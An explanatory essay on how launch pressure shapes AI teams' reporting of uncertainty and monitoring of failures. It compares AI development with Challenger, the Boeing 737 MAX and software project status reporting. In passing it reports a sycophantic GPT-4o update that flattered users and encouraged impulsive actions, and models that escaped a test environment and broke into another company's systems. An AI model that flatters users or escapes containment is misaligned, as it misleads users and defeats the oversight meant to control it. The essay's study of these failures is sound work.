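# How deployment pressure affects uncertainty reporting and failure monitoring in AI teams

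## What deployment pressure is and where it acts on an AI team

Deployment pressure is anything that discourages a team from delaying an AI release, or from releasing a system to fewer people or for fewer uses than planned. It can come from an announced launch date, a rival's launch, a revenue target or a promotion rule that counts shipped products. Researchers who study safety in hospitals, railways and power plants use the broader term "production pressure". Carayon (2007), in *Production Pressures*, a commentary on a medical error, uses a definition from anaesthesia research, which describes open or hidden pressures and incentives on staff "to place production, not safety, as their primary priority". Hashemian (2024), in *Production Pressure in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, describes a drive for output and efficiency that often compromises safety.

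The anaesthesia definition assumes the bad result, that safety has already come second. Deployment pressure only makes waiting harder, and a team can feel it and wait anyway. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did so in September 2026, when it held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns from its own researchers, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. We therefore need evidence, not a definition, to determine whether pressure changes what a team does.

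### How a model reaches its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then running in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps of that release in unusual detail.

It began with training. After a model's first, general round of training, developers show it examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The training team decides what to reward and how heavily. For this update, the team added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but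 OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Finding out how changes interact takes extra rounds of training and testing, and a team on a tight deadline may run fewer of them.

OpenAI then tested the update. It ran automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, had experienced staff talk with the model at length, ran safety evaluations, and gave the update to a small number of users to compare with the old version (an A/B test). The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Evaluation staff usually choose what to measure and how long to look, and when time is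 short, the easiest test to skip is one that nobody has written yet.

OpenAI launched the update because the automated results looked good and the A/B users liked it, although some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It later described the launch as the wrong call, but referred to the people who decided only as "we". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is more specific about who holds the authority. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a report on catastrophic risks, colleagues look for its weaknesses, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and a separate oversight trust. Both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic produces these reports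 every three to six months instead of with each model, but the officer also approves relevant deployment decisions.

At this step, a tight deadline leaves testers less time to test their suspicions with measurements. One way to protect that time is a release gate, a condition set in advance that a model must meet before release or wider use. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained a strong release gate, in which the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces that promise and describes how the February 2026 rewrite of the policy made such commitments more conditional.

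In a staged rollout, a company gives a model to a few users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Product and engineering managers generally set the pace, and a release date can shorten the pauses between stages, when problems that develop slowly can appear. OpenAI went from its small A/B test to full release between a Thursday and a Friday.

Once the model was in operation, OpenAI watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began reverting to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Engineers on duty can often make the quick fix, while a full reversal tends to need someone more senior. Both depend on people who are still monitoring the model, and a team that has moved on to its next launch has fewer of them.

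Companies usually use powerful new models themselves before releasing them to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, calls this stage "internal deployment" and places it between research and external release.

### Where the pressure comes from

Schedules are the most visible source of deployment pressure. In *Safety Culture Threat*, the National Energy Board, a Canadian regulator, listed signs of production pressure for managers to look out for: deadlines rest on overly optimistic assumptions, people need shortcuts to meet them, and leaders become less strict about procedures once work falls behind. Enforcement therefore loosens when people are most hurried and most likely to make mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI development with past industrial disasters, describes the same pattern of organisations cutting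 their safety margins to make up lost time.

Incentives can push towards release even when nobody has set a date. For example, an engineer whose promotion depends on shipping has a reason to favour launch at any time. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies set internal goals that reward releases and growth, while safety reviewers lack the power to veto a launch.

The third source is culture, meaning what people in an organisation treat as normal without being ordered to. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned in 2026 and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Culture also affects which departures from a safety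 rule people stop noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance.

The three sources of pressure call for different remedies. Delaying a launch by a month relieves the schedule but doesn't change the bonus scheme, and a new bonus scheme may do little in an office where everyone admires speed. Kroll and colleagues warn in particular against assuming that managers can install a culture like an operating system.

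A shortage of people or equipment is different from pressure, though the two are easy to confuse. In a case that Carayon discusses, an anaesthesiologist called in sick on the day a patient was due for electroconvulsive therapy, which usually takes less than ten minutes. The service had no plan for absences and rarely cancelled a case, so staff turned to a second anaesthesiologist who was already responsible for three operations. He protested, then agreed, and in his hurry gave the patient a longer-acting muscle relaxant than he intended. The patient needed help with breathing for about half an hour but suffered no lasting harm. The pressure here was the service's reluctance to postpone. A service that was equally short-staffed but used to postponing would have rebooked the patient.

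A rough way to tell whether an AI team's problem comes from deployment pressure is to ask whether a later deployment date would solve it. Another month would help if the team has a test for deception that takes a month to run, but it would change little if nobody knows how to test for deception. The distinction is harder to draw in practice because the managers who set the date often set staffing too, and Carayon counts inadequate staffing among the causes of production pressure.

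Pressure to do research fast is separate from pressure to deploy. A company can race to train a stronger model that it has no plan to release, and if it slows down, it loses research time rather than customers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a research slowdown, in which OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its isolated test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, described new safeguards as guiding the pace of development.

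But an unreleased model can still be in daily use. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported researchers' warnings that AI companies often run models internally without the safeguards in place. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described a debate at both companies about keeping the strongest models for internal use only, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Once staff rely on a model for their work, internal use comes to resemble a release, with users who want access and managers who want results, and the two pressures fall on many of the same people.

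### The safety work that pressure can squeeze

Uncertainty reporting means telling the people who decide on a release what the team does not know about the model. The report may be a number, such as the margin of error on a test score, or a comment, such as the GPT-4o testers' remark that the model felt slightly off. People report uncertainty more readily on teams with psychological safety, a shared belief that members can admit errors and raise doubts without punishment or humiliation.

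A human intervention point is a place in a system or process where a named person can review, stop or reverse what the AI does. A familiar example is the cord that stops an assembly line. Carayon recounts a study of NUMMI, a car plant where managers told workers that they could stop the line when something went wrong. Workers who did so were marked as the "weak link" and felt that they had let down the people further along, so stopping the line was not a real option despite the managers' permission. In the GPT-4o case, the launch decision and the rollback were both intervention points, and OpenAI used the rollback.

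Failure instrumentation is the set of logs, monitors, alerts and tests that make failures visible to the team. OpenAI's monitoring revealed the sycophancy within two days of full release, but the company lacked the test that might have revealed it beforehand.

All this work takes money and time before a release, while the benefits come afterwards, often to somebody else. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A manager can see that figure in a budget, but nobody can enter with any confidence the value of catching a failure early or preventing it. That benefit may also go to a user who would have acted on bad advice, or to a colleague on duty months later. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial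 priorities".

Developers get some of the benefit of preventing failures, because public failures hurt them too. OpenAI, for example, had to make a hurried rollback and give an embarrassing explanation. Developers' share of the benefit is probably smallest for harms that build slowly or that nobody can trace to a particular model.

### What each kind of evidence can show about cause

Accident inquiries provide the most detailed evidence, because investigators can read internal memos, question witnesses and reconstruct who knew what on which day. But since inquiries begin only after something has gone wrong, they can find pressure before an accident but not how often the same pressure led to nothing. Even in a single case, it may remain unclear whether pressure caused the accident. Kroll and colleagues cite the submarine USS *Scorpion*, lost after the US Navy cut safety-critical work from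 an overhaul to return it to service sooner. The Navy never established for certain why it sank. Goh, Love and colleagues (2012), in *Organizational Accidents*, observed that production pressure is often used to explain accidents, but that theories of accidents had not dealt adequately with its complex relationship to safety. Applying such findings to AI also requires an argument by analogy, which can suggest where to look in an AI company but cannot replace direct investigation.

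Measuring pressure directly as it happens would help. *Production pressure and its relationship to safety* (Hashemian and Triantis, 2023) reviewed research across industries and called for systems to monitor this pressure. Hashemian later developed a measure that compares efficiency with safety outcomes every hour, and applied it at Belgium's national railway company. An AI developer would struggle to copy this because major model updates provide far fewer data points than an hourly record. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

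Surveys reach more people and produce counts. Carayon cites one in which 49% of anaesthesiologists had seen a colleague pressured to proceed in a way they considered unsafe, though it doesn't show how many patients were harmed. In *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* (2013), employees had an average of 2.84 accidents each and reported 0.49 of them, or roughly one in six. Those who felt more production pressure had more accidents and left more of them unreported. Pressure may have caused the underreporting, but a badly run workplace could produce both, and someone who has just had an accident may also judge the pressure to be greater. Because disasters are rare, safety researchers also study near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a driver running a red light at an empty crossing. Underreporting may affect this method too, since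 near misses are even easier to leave out of a report than accidents.

Interviews are better at recovering what people thought they were doing and why, but studies usually include few of them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety tests for AI, reports five interviews with participants recruited through professional networks and social media.

 Five people can describe a practice in detail, but they cannot show how common it is.

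Observing people at work can show behavior that interviews miss, though its cause can remain just as unclear. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) followed 14 software developers as they used AI coding assistants, and 12 of them put no security considerations in their first instructions. One participant blamed executives who push AI adoption without understanding its weaknesses. Another was satisfied with his result in the study but said he would not be satisfied with it in his actual job. The researchers could not tell whether the low stakes of the session, time pressure or something more lasting about working with such tools explained the difference.

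An experiment could separate those explanations by randomly assigning one group a tight deadline and another a loose one. But the pressure would be less realistic, because a laboratory volunteer's career does not depend on the launch. Experiments on dissent have had a similar problem. Kroll and colleagues point to studies in which researchers assigned someone to argue against the group, which had limited effect when the others could tell that the dissent was not authentic. An assigned deadline may likewise be a weak substitute for a real one.

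Company incident reports contain details that outsiders could not otherwise get, such as the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but the company chooses what to include. OpenAI does not list a deadline among the causes of that failure, which may mean that no deadline mattered or that the company left it out. The case therefore shows where deployment pressure could act but is not evidence that it did.

Insiders can fill some of that gap. Robinson saw 12 launches up close, but he is one person and wrote after he had resigned. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, and some employees told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Those fears are better evidence of how much staff trust their executives than of what happened in any particular launch.

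## How a release schedule shifts the burden of proof

Before a release, either the people who want to go ahead must show that the system is safe, or the people who want to wait must show that it is dangerous. This burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the side that carries it then loses. The day before the US space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers who wanted to postpone the launch found that the burden had moved to them, and they could not meet it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after takeoff, killing all seven astronauts.

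Vaughan developed her idea of the normalization of deviance from the Challenger disaster in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023), Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues summarise it as a cycle. People depart from a safety rule and nothing bad happens, so the departure comes to seem routine and becomes the baseline for the next one.

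### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. At every joint, two rubber O-rings held back the hot gas, the second as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the warnings back to 1977. In a pressure test that year, the joint opened slightly, although the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design alone was unacceptable. Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause significant problems, and the design did not change.

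Nobody expected hot gas to reach the O-rings that sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. The shuttle landed safely, and the top-level review before the next flight did not cover the damage. A year later, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, and they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers later said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who approved it denied any connection.

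After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, and NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed, so only the backup ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a "launch constraint", a formal flag that the problem had to be resolved before the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger.

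In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman attacked the reasoning behind these limits. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached a third of the depth at which an O-ring failed in tests. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through. Even if the bridge stays up, it has no safety factor, because its engineers never meant the beam to crack. The O-ring damage showed that nobody fully understood the joint, so nobody could rule out three times as much damage on the next flight.

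### The evening before the launch

The forecast for the morning of Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight was 53°F, and soot had got past the primary rings on that flight. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill a gap. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, while one at 50°F had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. On a conference call the evening before the launch, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

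According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, then said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for waiting. Jerry Mason, a senior executive, then asked Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

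Lund later said that Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its claim to be ready, but that this time Thiokol had tried to prove it was not ready. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Boisjoly described the same reversal. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the commission that his colleagues had found the temperature evidence "inconclusive" and had therefore recommended a launch. Under the usual rule, inconclusive evidence would have been a reason not to launch.

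The engineers had no realistic way to meet such a demand. As Feynman pointed out at the commission's hearing, five of the seals held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He knew only that conditions were getting worse and went beyond anything the team had data for.

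The testimony is less clear about how much the schedule contributed to the reversal. NASA had already called off a launch the day before because of wind. Boisjoly felt that Thiokol's managers were under heavy pressure, but he inferred this from the tone of the NASA officials on the call. When commission staff asked Mason about Mulloy's remark that NASA would be unable to launch until April, Mason replied that it had made little difference to him.

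Hindsight also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. That evening the managers compared only the flights with damaged rings and saw no trend with temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. These counts cover only the joints between segments, the kind that failed. The commission's list of incidents also includes damage to the nozzle joints, which raises the number of warm flights with some heat damage to ten of the 20.

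A second change could also have obscured the pattern. From February 1984, technicians checked the segment joints for leaks with air at higher pressure, which blew holes in the protective putty and let gas through to the rings. All four cold flights came after that change. But even among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damaged segment joints, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. The pattern was therefore real and could be found in the existing data, but somebody had to think of the right comparison in the middle of an argument. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for the preceding years, because Ray had objected in 1977 and Boisjoly had warned in writing in July 1985 of a catastrophe with loss of life.

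### What a run of successes can show

Feynman found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth. If the risk was the same on each flight, the chance of completing the first 24 safely was about 79% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and almost 100% at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. A clean record was likely either way, so it was weak evidence about which estimate was right. Even a risk of 1 in 25, roughly the failure rate Feynman cites for nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, would have left a 38% chance of 24 successes. One loss in 25 flights is much stronger evidence, because the chance of at least one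 was about 22% at the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 at the managers'.

Engineers disagreed with each other, as well as with managers, about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail, so the usual contrast between engineers and managers is too simple. Feynman recorded an estimate of 1 in 300 from engineers at Marshall and 1 in 10,000 from engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that built the engines. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Managers gave the most optimistic estimate, 1 in 100,000.

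Feynman studied the main engines because they had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and he wanted to know whether the boosters were a special case. He found that officials had loosened the rules for the engines too. At first, engineers could approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. For certain turbine blades, officials later set the limit at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already seen a crack. Some then argued that only a complete break should count as a failure.

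The rules for the engines had loosened too, so the problem extended beyond the part that failed. This helps answer a common objection to disaster research, that investigators look for faults only where something has gone wrong. But the engines did not fail, so loosened rules are a poor guide to whether or where an accident will happen.

### Drift or calculation

In Vaughan's account, competent people sincerely believed that the launch was safe because their organisation had kept giving them reasons to think so. A rival explanation is that managers knew the danger and accepted it to keep to the schedule. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, call this the "amoral calculator" model, in which people weigh what they would gain and lose by breaking a safety rule and break it when the gain is greater.

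Much of the testimony supports her. Michael Weeks, who approved the 1983 waiver, told the commission that the boosters were "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Mulloy and his colleagues discussed erosion in review meetings, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had hoped to conceal the risk. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in normal temperatures.

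Some of the steps that preserved this confidence look more deliberate. In December 1985 Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, asked to formally close the O-ring problem, although nobody had solved it. Closing it would have ended its review before every flight. When the commission's chairman asked why he had made the request, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The managers probably did not think they were gambling with lives, but some of them chose to stop looking at evidence that might have shown they were.

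The commission put more weight on communication. It thought the launch would have been "highly unlikely" if top officials had known all the facts. Yet Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the history of erosion in August 1985, and the commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require action before the next flight. NASA flew anyway because the same briefing concluded that it was safe. Better information would not have been enough if the people receiving it had already learned to treat erosion as normal.

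The two explanations also call for different remedies, because a penalty can deter people who know they are taking a risk but has little effect on those who see none.

### Four mechanisms, and the evidence that they are general

Barkett and colleagues summarise the research on such failures as four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and gradually shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution. Past success gives false assurance, because people take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. In what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, ordinary divisions of labour and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Finally, independent oversight weakens as regulators and companies come to work together and trust each other.

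Challenger is an example of structural secrecy. After the cold flight of January 1985, managers at Marshall were warned in an 18-page analysis that low temperature made leaks more likely. When the analysis reached the top-level review, it was a one-page chart that left out temperature. The senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch also didn't know about Mulloy's constraint or his waivers.

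To show that the mechanisms are general, Barkett and colleagues cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues, which they describe as finding consistent evidence in every sector examined. That makes the review sound stronger than it is. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for phrases such as "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization". They found 147 papers and kept 33, on fields including healthcare, oil and gas, aviation, rail and nuclear power. One researcher coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven components:

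- risk normalization, meaning that people become less sensitive to danger
- production pressure
- the design of procedures and workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of negative consequences
- the response to early warnings

Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. In one example, clinicians disconnected monitors before patients had fully woken from anaesthesia so they could free the operating room sooner. Risk normalization appeared in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries but only three of the healthcare papers. The reviewers suggest that a medical culture of individual blame may make people less willing to discuss risk normalization.

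The review's search terms selected papers that already used the concept, so it was bound to find the concept in every industry it covered. It cannot show how common the process is or how often it ends in an accident. Most of the papers were conceptual or relied on existing reports, and the reviewers did not grade the papers' quality. They call their model "preliminary and untested". Its components only partly match the four mechanisms. Both lists include production pressure and the lack of bad consequences, but the model has no separate component for weakened oversight.

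### Weakened oversight at Boeing

The best example of weakened oversight is Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. According to Barkett and colleagues, the trouble began when Airbus announced a competing aircraft, the A320neo. Boeing modified the 737 instead of designing a new plane because modification was faster and cheaper, and spared airlines from paying for simulator training. But the new, larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. In both crashes the sensor sent faulty data, and the pilots could not overcome the software.

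The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, was supposed to provide an independent check, but Boeing employees acting as its representatives did much of the safety analysis. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had also overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing offered regulators the system's record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots. NASA managers had also drawn false assurance from past flights, though those were the shuttle's own.

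The case fits Vaughan's theory less well in other respects. The MAX had no long history of damaged but successful flights, and Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. That is close to the calculating behaviour that the theory is meant to replace as an explanation. Under either explanation, if pressure has distorted a company's judgement, a regulator that relies on the company's analysis will probably inherit the distortion.

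### Whether the pattern carries over to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues conclude that AI companies are predisposed to the same drift. Their conclusion depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

The evidence that the four mechanisms helped cause earlier disasters is strong for Challenger. For Boeing, it is good on commercial pressure and oversight. But Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases cannot show how often the mechanisms lead to failure, because every case ended in disaster.

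A bolder claim is that the burden of proof has already reversed at AI companies, in a way "structurally identical" to NASA. The works cited for it are mostly about competition and races, including a mathematical model of an AI race and a 2014 book, and offer no evidence from release meetings. On paper, Anthropic's required risk reports put the burden on those who want to release. But NASA's procedures were also sound on paper, and required contractors to certify in writing that their parts were ready to fly.

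OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is a closer parallel. Like Boisjoly, the testers who found the model slightly off had an informed worry that they could not quantify. We have no account of the discussion, so we don't know whether anyone asked them to prove that the update was harmful.

Barkett and colleagues say that AI companies also draw reassurance from past success, because each model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. The arithmetic of the 24 shuttle flights applies only partly to AI models. Millions of people use a popular chatbot, so common faults show up quickly, as the sycophancy did, and a company can restore the previous version. A record without incidents is much weaker evidence about rare and severe failures, especially when the next model is more capable than the one the record comes from.

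As evidence of structural secrecy, the paper relies largely on safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products came first. These accounts matter, but people who resign in protest are not typical employees. The evidence on oversight is stronger. AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing helped certify its own aircraft. However, "erosion" is a slightly misleading word because AI never had an equivalent of the FAA.

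A deeper problem with the analogy is that deviance requires a norm. NASA had a written rule that the joint needed a backup, and everyone agreed that the rings should not burn. AI developers often have no such standard. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it broke no rule on the subject when it released the GPT-4o update. Barkett and colleagues reply that common practice then becomes the standard by default. That may be just as dangerous, but it differs from the process Vaughan described, and developers would have to write a first rule rather than restore an old one.

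Companies' published promises are a better test because outsiders can see them change. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and made its promise to pause more conditional. This could be normalization, or the company may have learned which promises were workable. Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing the two by looking at when companies make revisions. Learning should follow new safety information, while normalization should follow competitors' moves. This method requires many revisions, so it can't settle the question for a single rewrite, and the paper presents it as future work.

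Normalization continues more easily when no harm is visible, so a public failure can break the cycle. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's live systems. Barkett and colleagues treat this as a sign that the danger is real, but OpenAI later paused training of its most advanced models, which looks more like learning than drift. Such lessons can fade, as they did at NASA, which redesigned its practices after Challenger but lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 to another known fault that it had come to tolerate.

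### Permanent rush and symbolic compliance

After a launch date passes, a team can go back to the checks it skipped. Kroll and colleagues describe a worse situation, which they call a permanent rush culture, where the team never gets a calmer period to catch up. One of their examples is Chernobyl. Soviet leaders wanted nuclear plants built quickly, and the industry got used to ignoring design flaws. On the night of the 1986 accident, operators had delayed a safety test by many hours so the plant could keep supplying factories trying to meet end-of-quarter quotas. The test fell to a late shift that did not recognise the hazard.

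Kroll and colleagues see similar schedule pressure in AI, in talk of a race, short product cycles, and unstable test versions that other businesses come to depend on. If they are right, postponing one release would help an AI team less than postponing a launch would have helped NASA, because the next deadline would already be close. But their paper synthesizes accident research and does not measure how often AI teams postpone safety work or whether they return to it.

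They also warn about symbolic compliance, in which an organisation produces the signs of safety without reducing the risk. Documents and audits can help people find problems, but they can also become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". This supports Barkett and colleagues' claim that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. In the Challenger case, for example, the commission found that NASA had followed the steps of its review process, but that the resulting stack of paper, several inches thick, did not mention the O-ring problem.

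A practical test for symbolic compliance is whether a bad result ever changes a decision. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a safety audit is if leaders routinely ship products that fail it. By this test, AI companies' safety work is not purely symbolic, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. However, one delay does not show how many other warnings companies ignored.

### Whether drift is inevitable

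The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" is more pessimistic. It holds that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Serious accidents in these systems are inevitable, even if no one is careless. His best-known case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and operators faced confusing and partly contradictory instruments. Barkett and colleagues accept this reading but add that years of informal workarounds had left the operators unprepared. If Perrow is right about a system, removing deployment pressure would make accidents rarer but would not prevent them all.

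"High-reliability organisations", as researchers call them, run dangerous systems with few serious accidents, despite imperfect equipment. According to Kroll and colleagues, they treat small irregularities as problems that need attention, respect maintenance as much as innovation, have people cross-check each other's work, and investigate failures without first looking for someone to blame. NASA did almost the opposite when it began to treat a certain amount of unexpected erosion as acceptable.

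These organisations are a serious objection to the claim that pressure inevitably leads to disaster, but a weaker one to the claim that it makes disaster more likely, partly because researchers chose them for their success, just as others chose Challenger for its failure. Their methods may also be hard to copy in AI. An engineer could measure how much of a recovered O-ring had burned away. With an AI model, as Barkett and colleagues concede, it is often unclear whether an odd response is a warning or normal behaviour, and a team that cannot tell the difference will struggle to investigate every anomaly.

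## Why engineers hold back or soften bad news

An organisation can investigate only the irregularities that somebody reports, but people often delay bad news for their superiors, soften it or keep it to themselves. Researchers call this tendency the mum effect. Even when someone does give a warning, managers may not act on it. On the evening before Challenger's launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly argued for a delay, and his managers overrode him. Deployment pressure could plausibly cause both problems, and surveys outside AI support that suspicion. But an experiment that varied a project's deadline found that urgency made people slightly more willing to report.

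### Status reports on software projects

HealthCare.gov, a US government website for buying health insurance, opened in October 2013 with faults so serious that for two weeks they seemed to endanger the whole health reform. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, the project had a tight testing schedule, and its requirements were still changing less than two weeks before launch. Some members of Congress complained that they had been told as late as September that everything was on track. Outside consultants had given a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials were briefed on it in April, but the warning did not reach everyone who relied on the project's reports.

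In the article, Mark Keil, Jeff Smith, Charles Iacovou and Ronald Thompson drew on 14 studies of information technology projects. For one of these, Keil and two other researchers reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers. The managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, according to an extract on the blog Shyam's Slide Share Presentations (2014). The bias was more than twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse, so more than 40% of reports were too optimistic and fewer than 20% too pessimistic. An executive could not correct for this by assuming every project was in worse shape than reported, because about 40% of reports were unbiased and some exaggerated the trouble.

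These figures show that biased reports are common, but not whether pressure produces them. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who worked on computer systems for government agencies, offers slightly more evidence about the cause. Bias was more likely on projects that were large, important and weakly controlled. Executives are usually eager to see important projects finished, so this fits the idea that pressure encourages bias. However, important projects also tend to be complicated, which makes their status harder to judge accurately.

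Subordinates also seem to report less accurately the more powerful they think the project's leader is, according to research described in Carrier Management (2014), a trade publication that summarised the 14 studies. Companies often put a senior executive in charge of a major project to help it get money and staff, but they may get less accurate reports as a result.

Audits can backfire in a similar way. In one study of state government managers who reported to an oversight board, some people tried to thwart the auditors when questioned. The auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and examined them more closely, which made the staff more defensive and their reports less accurate. An AI company that adds safety reviewers could start the same cycle if engineers see the reviewers as opponents. The example shows only that this can happen, since troubled projects are also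 the most likely to attract auditors.

### An experiment on deadlines and blame

*Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) tests time pressure more directly. In an earlier version of the study, which appears in full in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007), 192 undergraduates from an introductory information systems course each read about a software project and imagined being on the team. One of the project's two main modules had a serious defect, and the company had promised the finished system to an important customer.

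The researchers randomly varied two details. Some students read that the defect was urgent and delivery was due within one month, while others read that delivery was due in 12 months, with no particular urgency. The faulty module was either the student's own responsibility or the work of an outside supplier. The students then rated, on seven-point scales, how willing they would be to tell their boss. The researchers excluded 33 students who had misunderstood the scenario or skipped questions, leaving 159.

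The analysis followed a model from research on whistle-blowing. In this model, people first judge whether a problem ought to be reported, then whether it is their own duty to report it, and this sense of duty affects their willingness to report. The strength of each link is given by a path coefficient, which is the change in one answer, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in another.

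Students who felt more urgency were more likely to think that somebody ought to report the defect (0.22) and that the duty was theirs (0.12). The first judgement strengthened the sense of duty (0.61), and duty increased willingness to report (0.49). Multiplying along the links gives the total effect of urgency on willingness:

(0.22 × 0.61 + 0.12) × 0.49 ≈ 0.12

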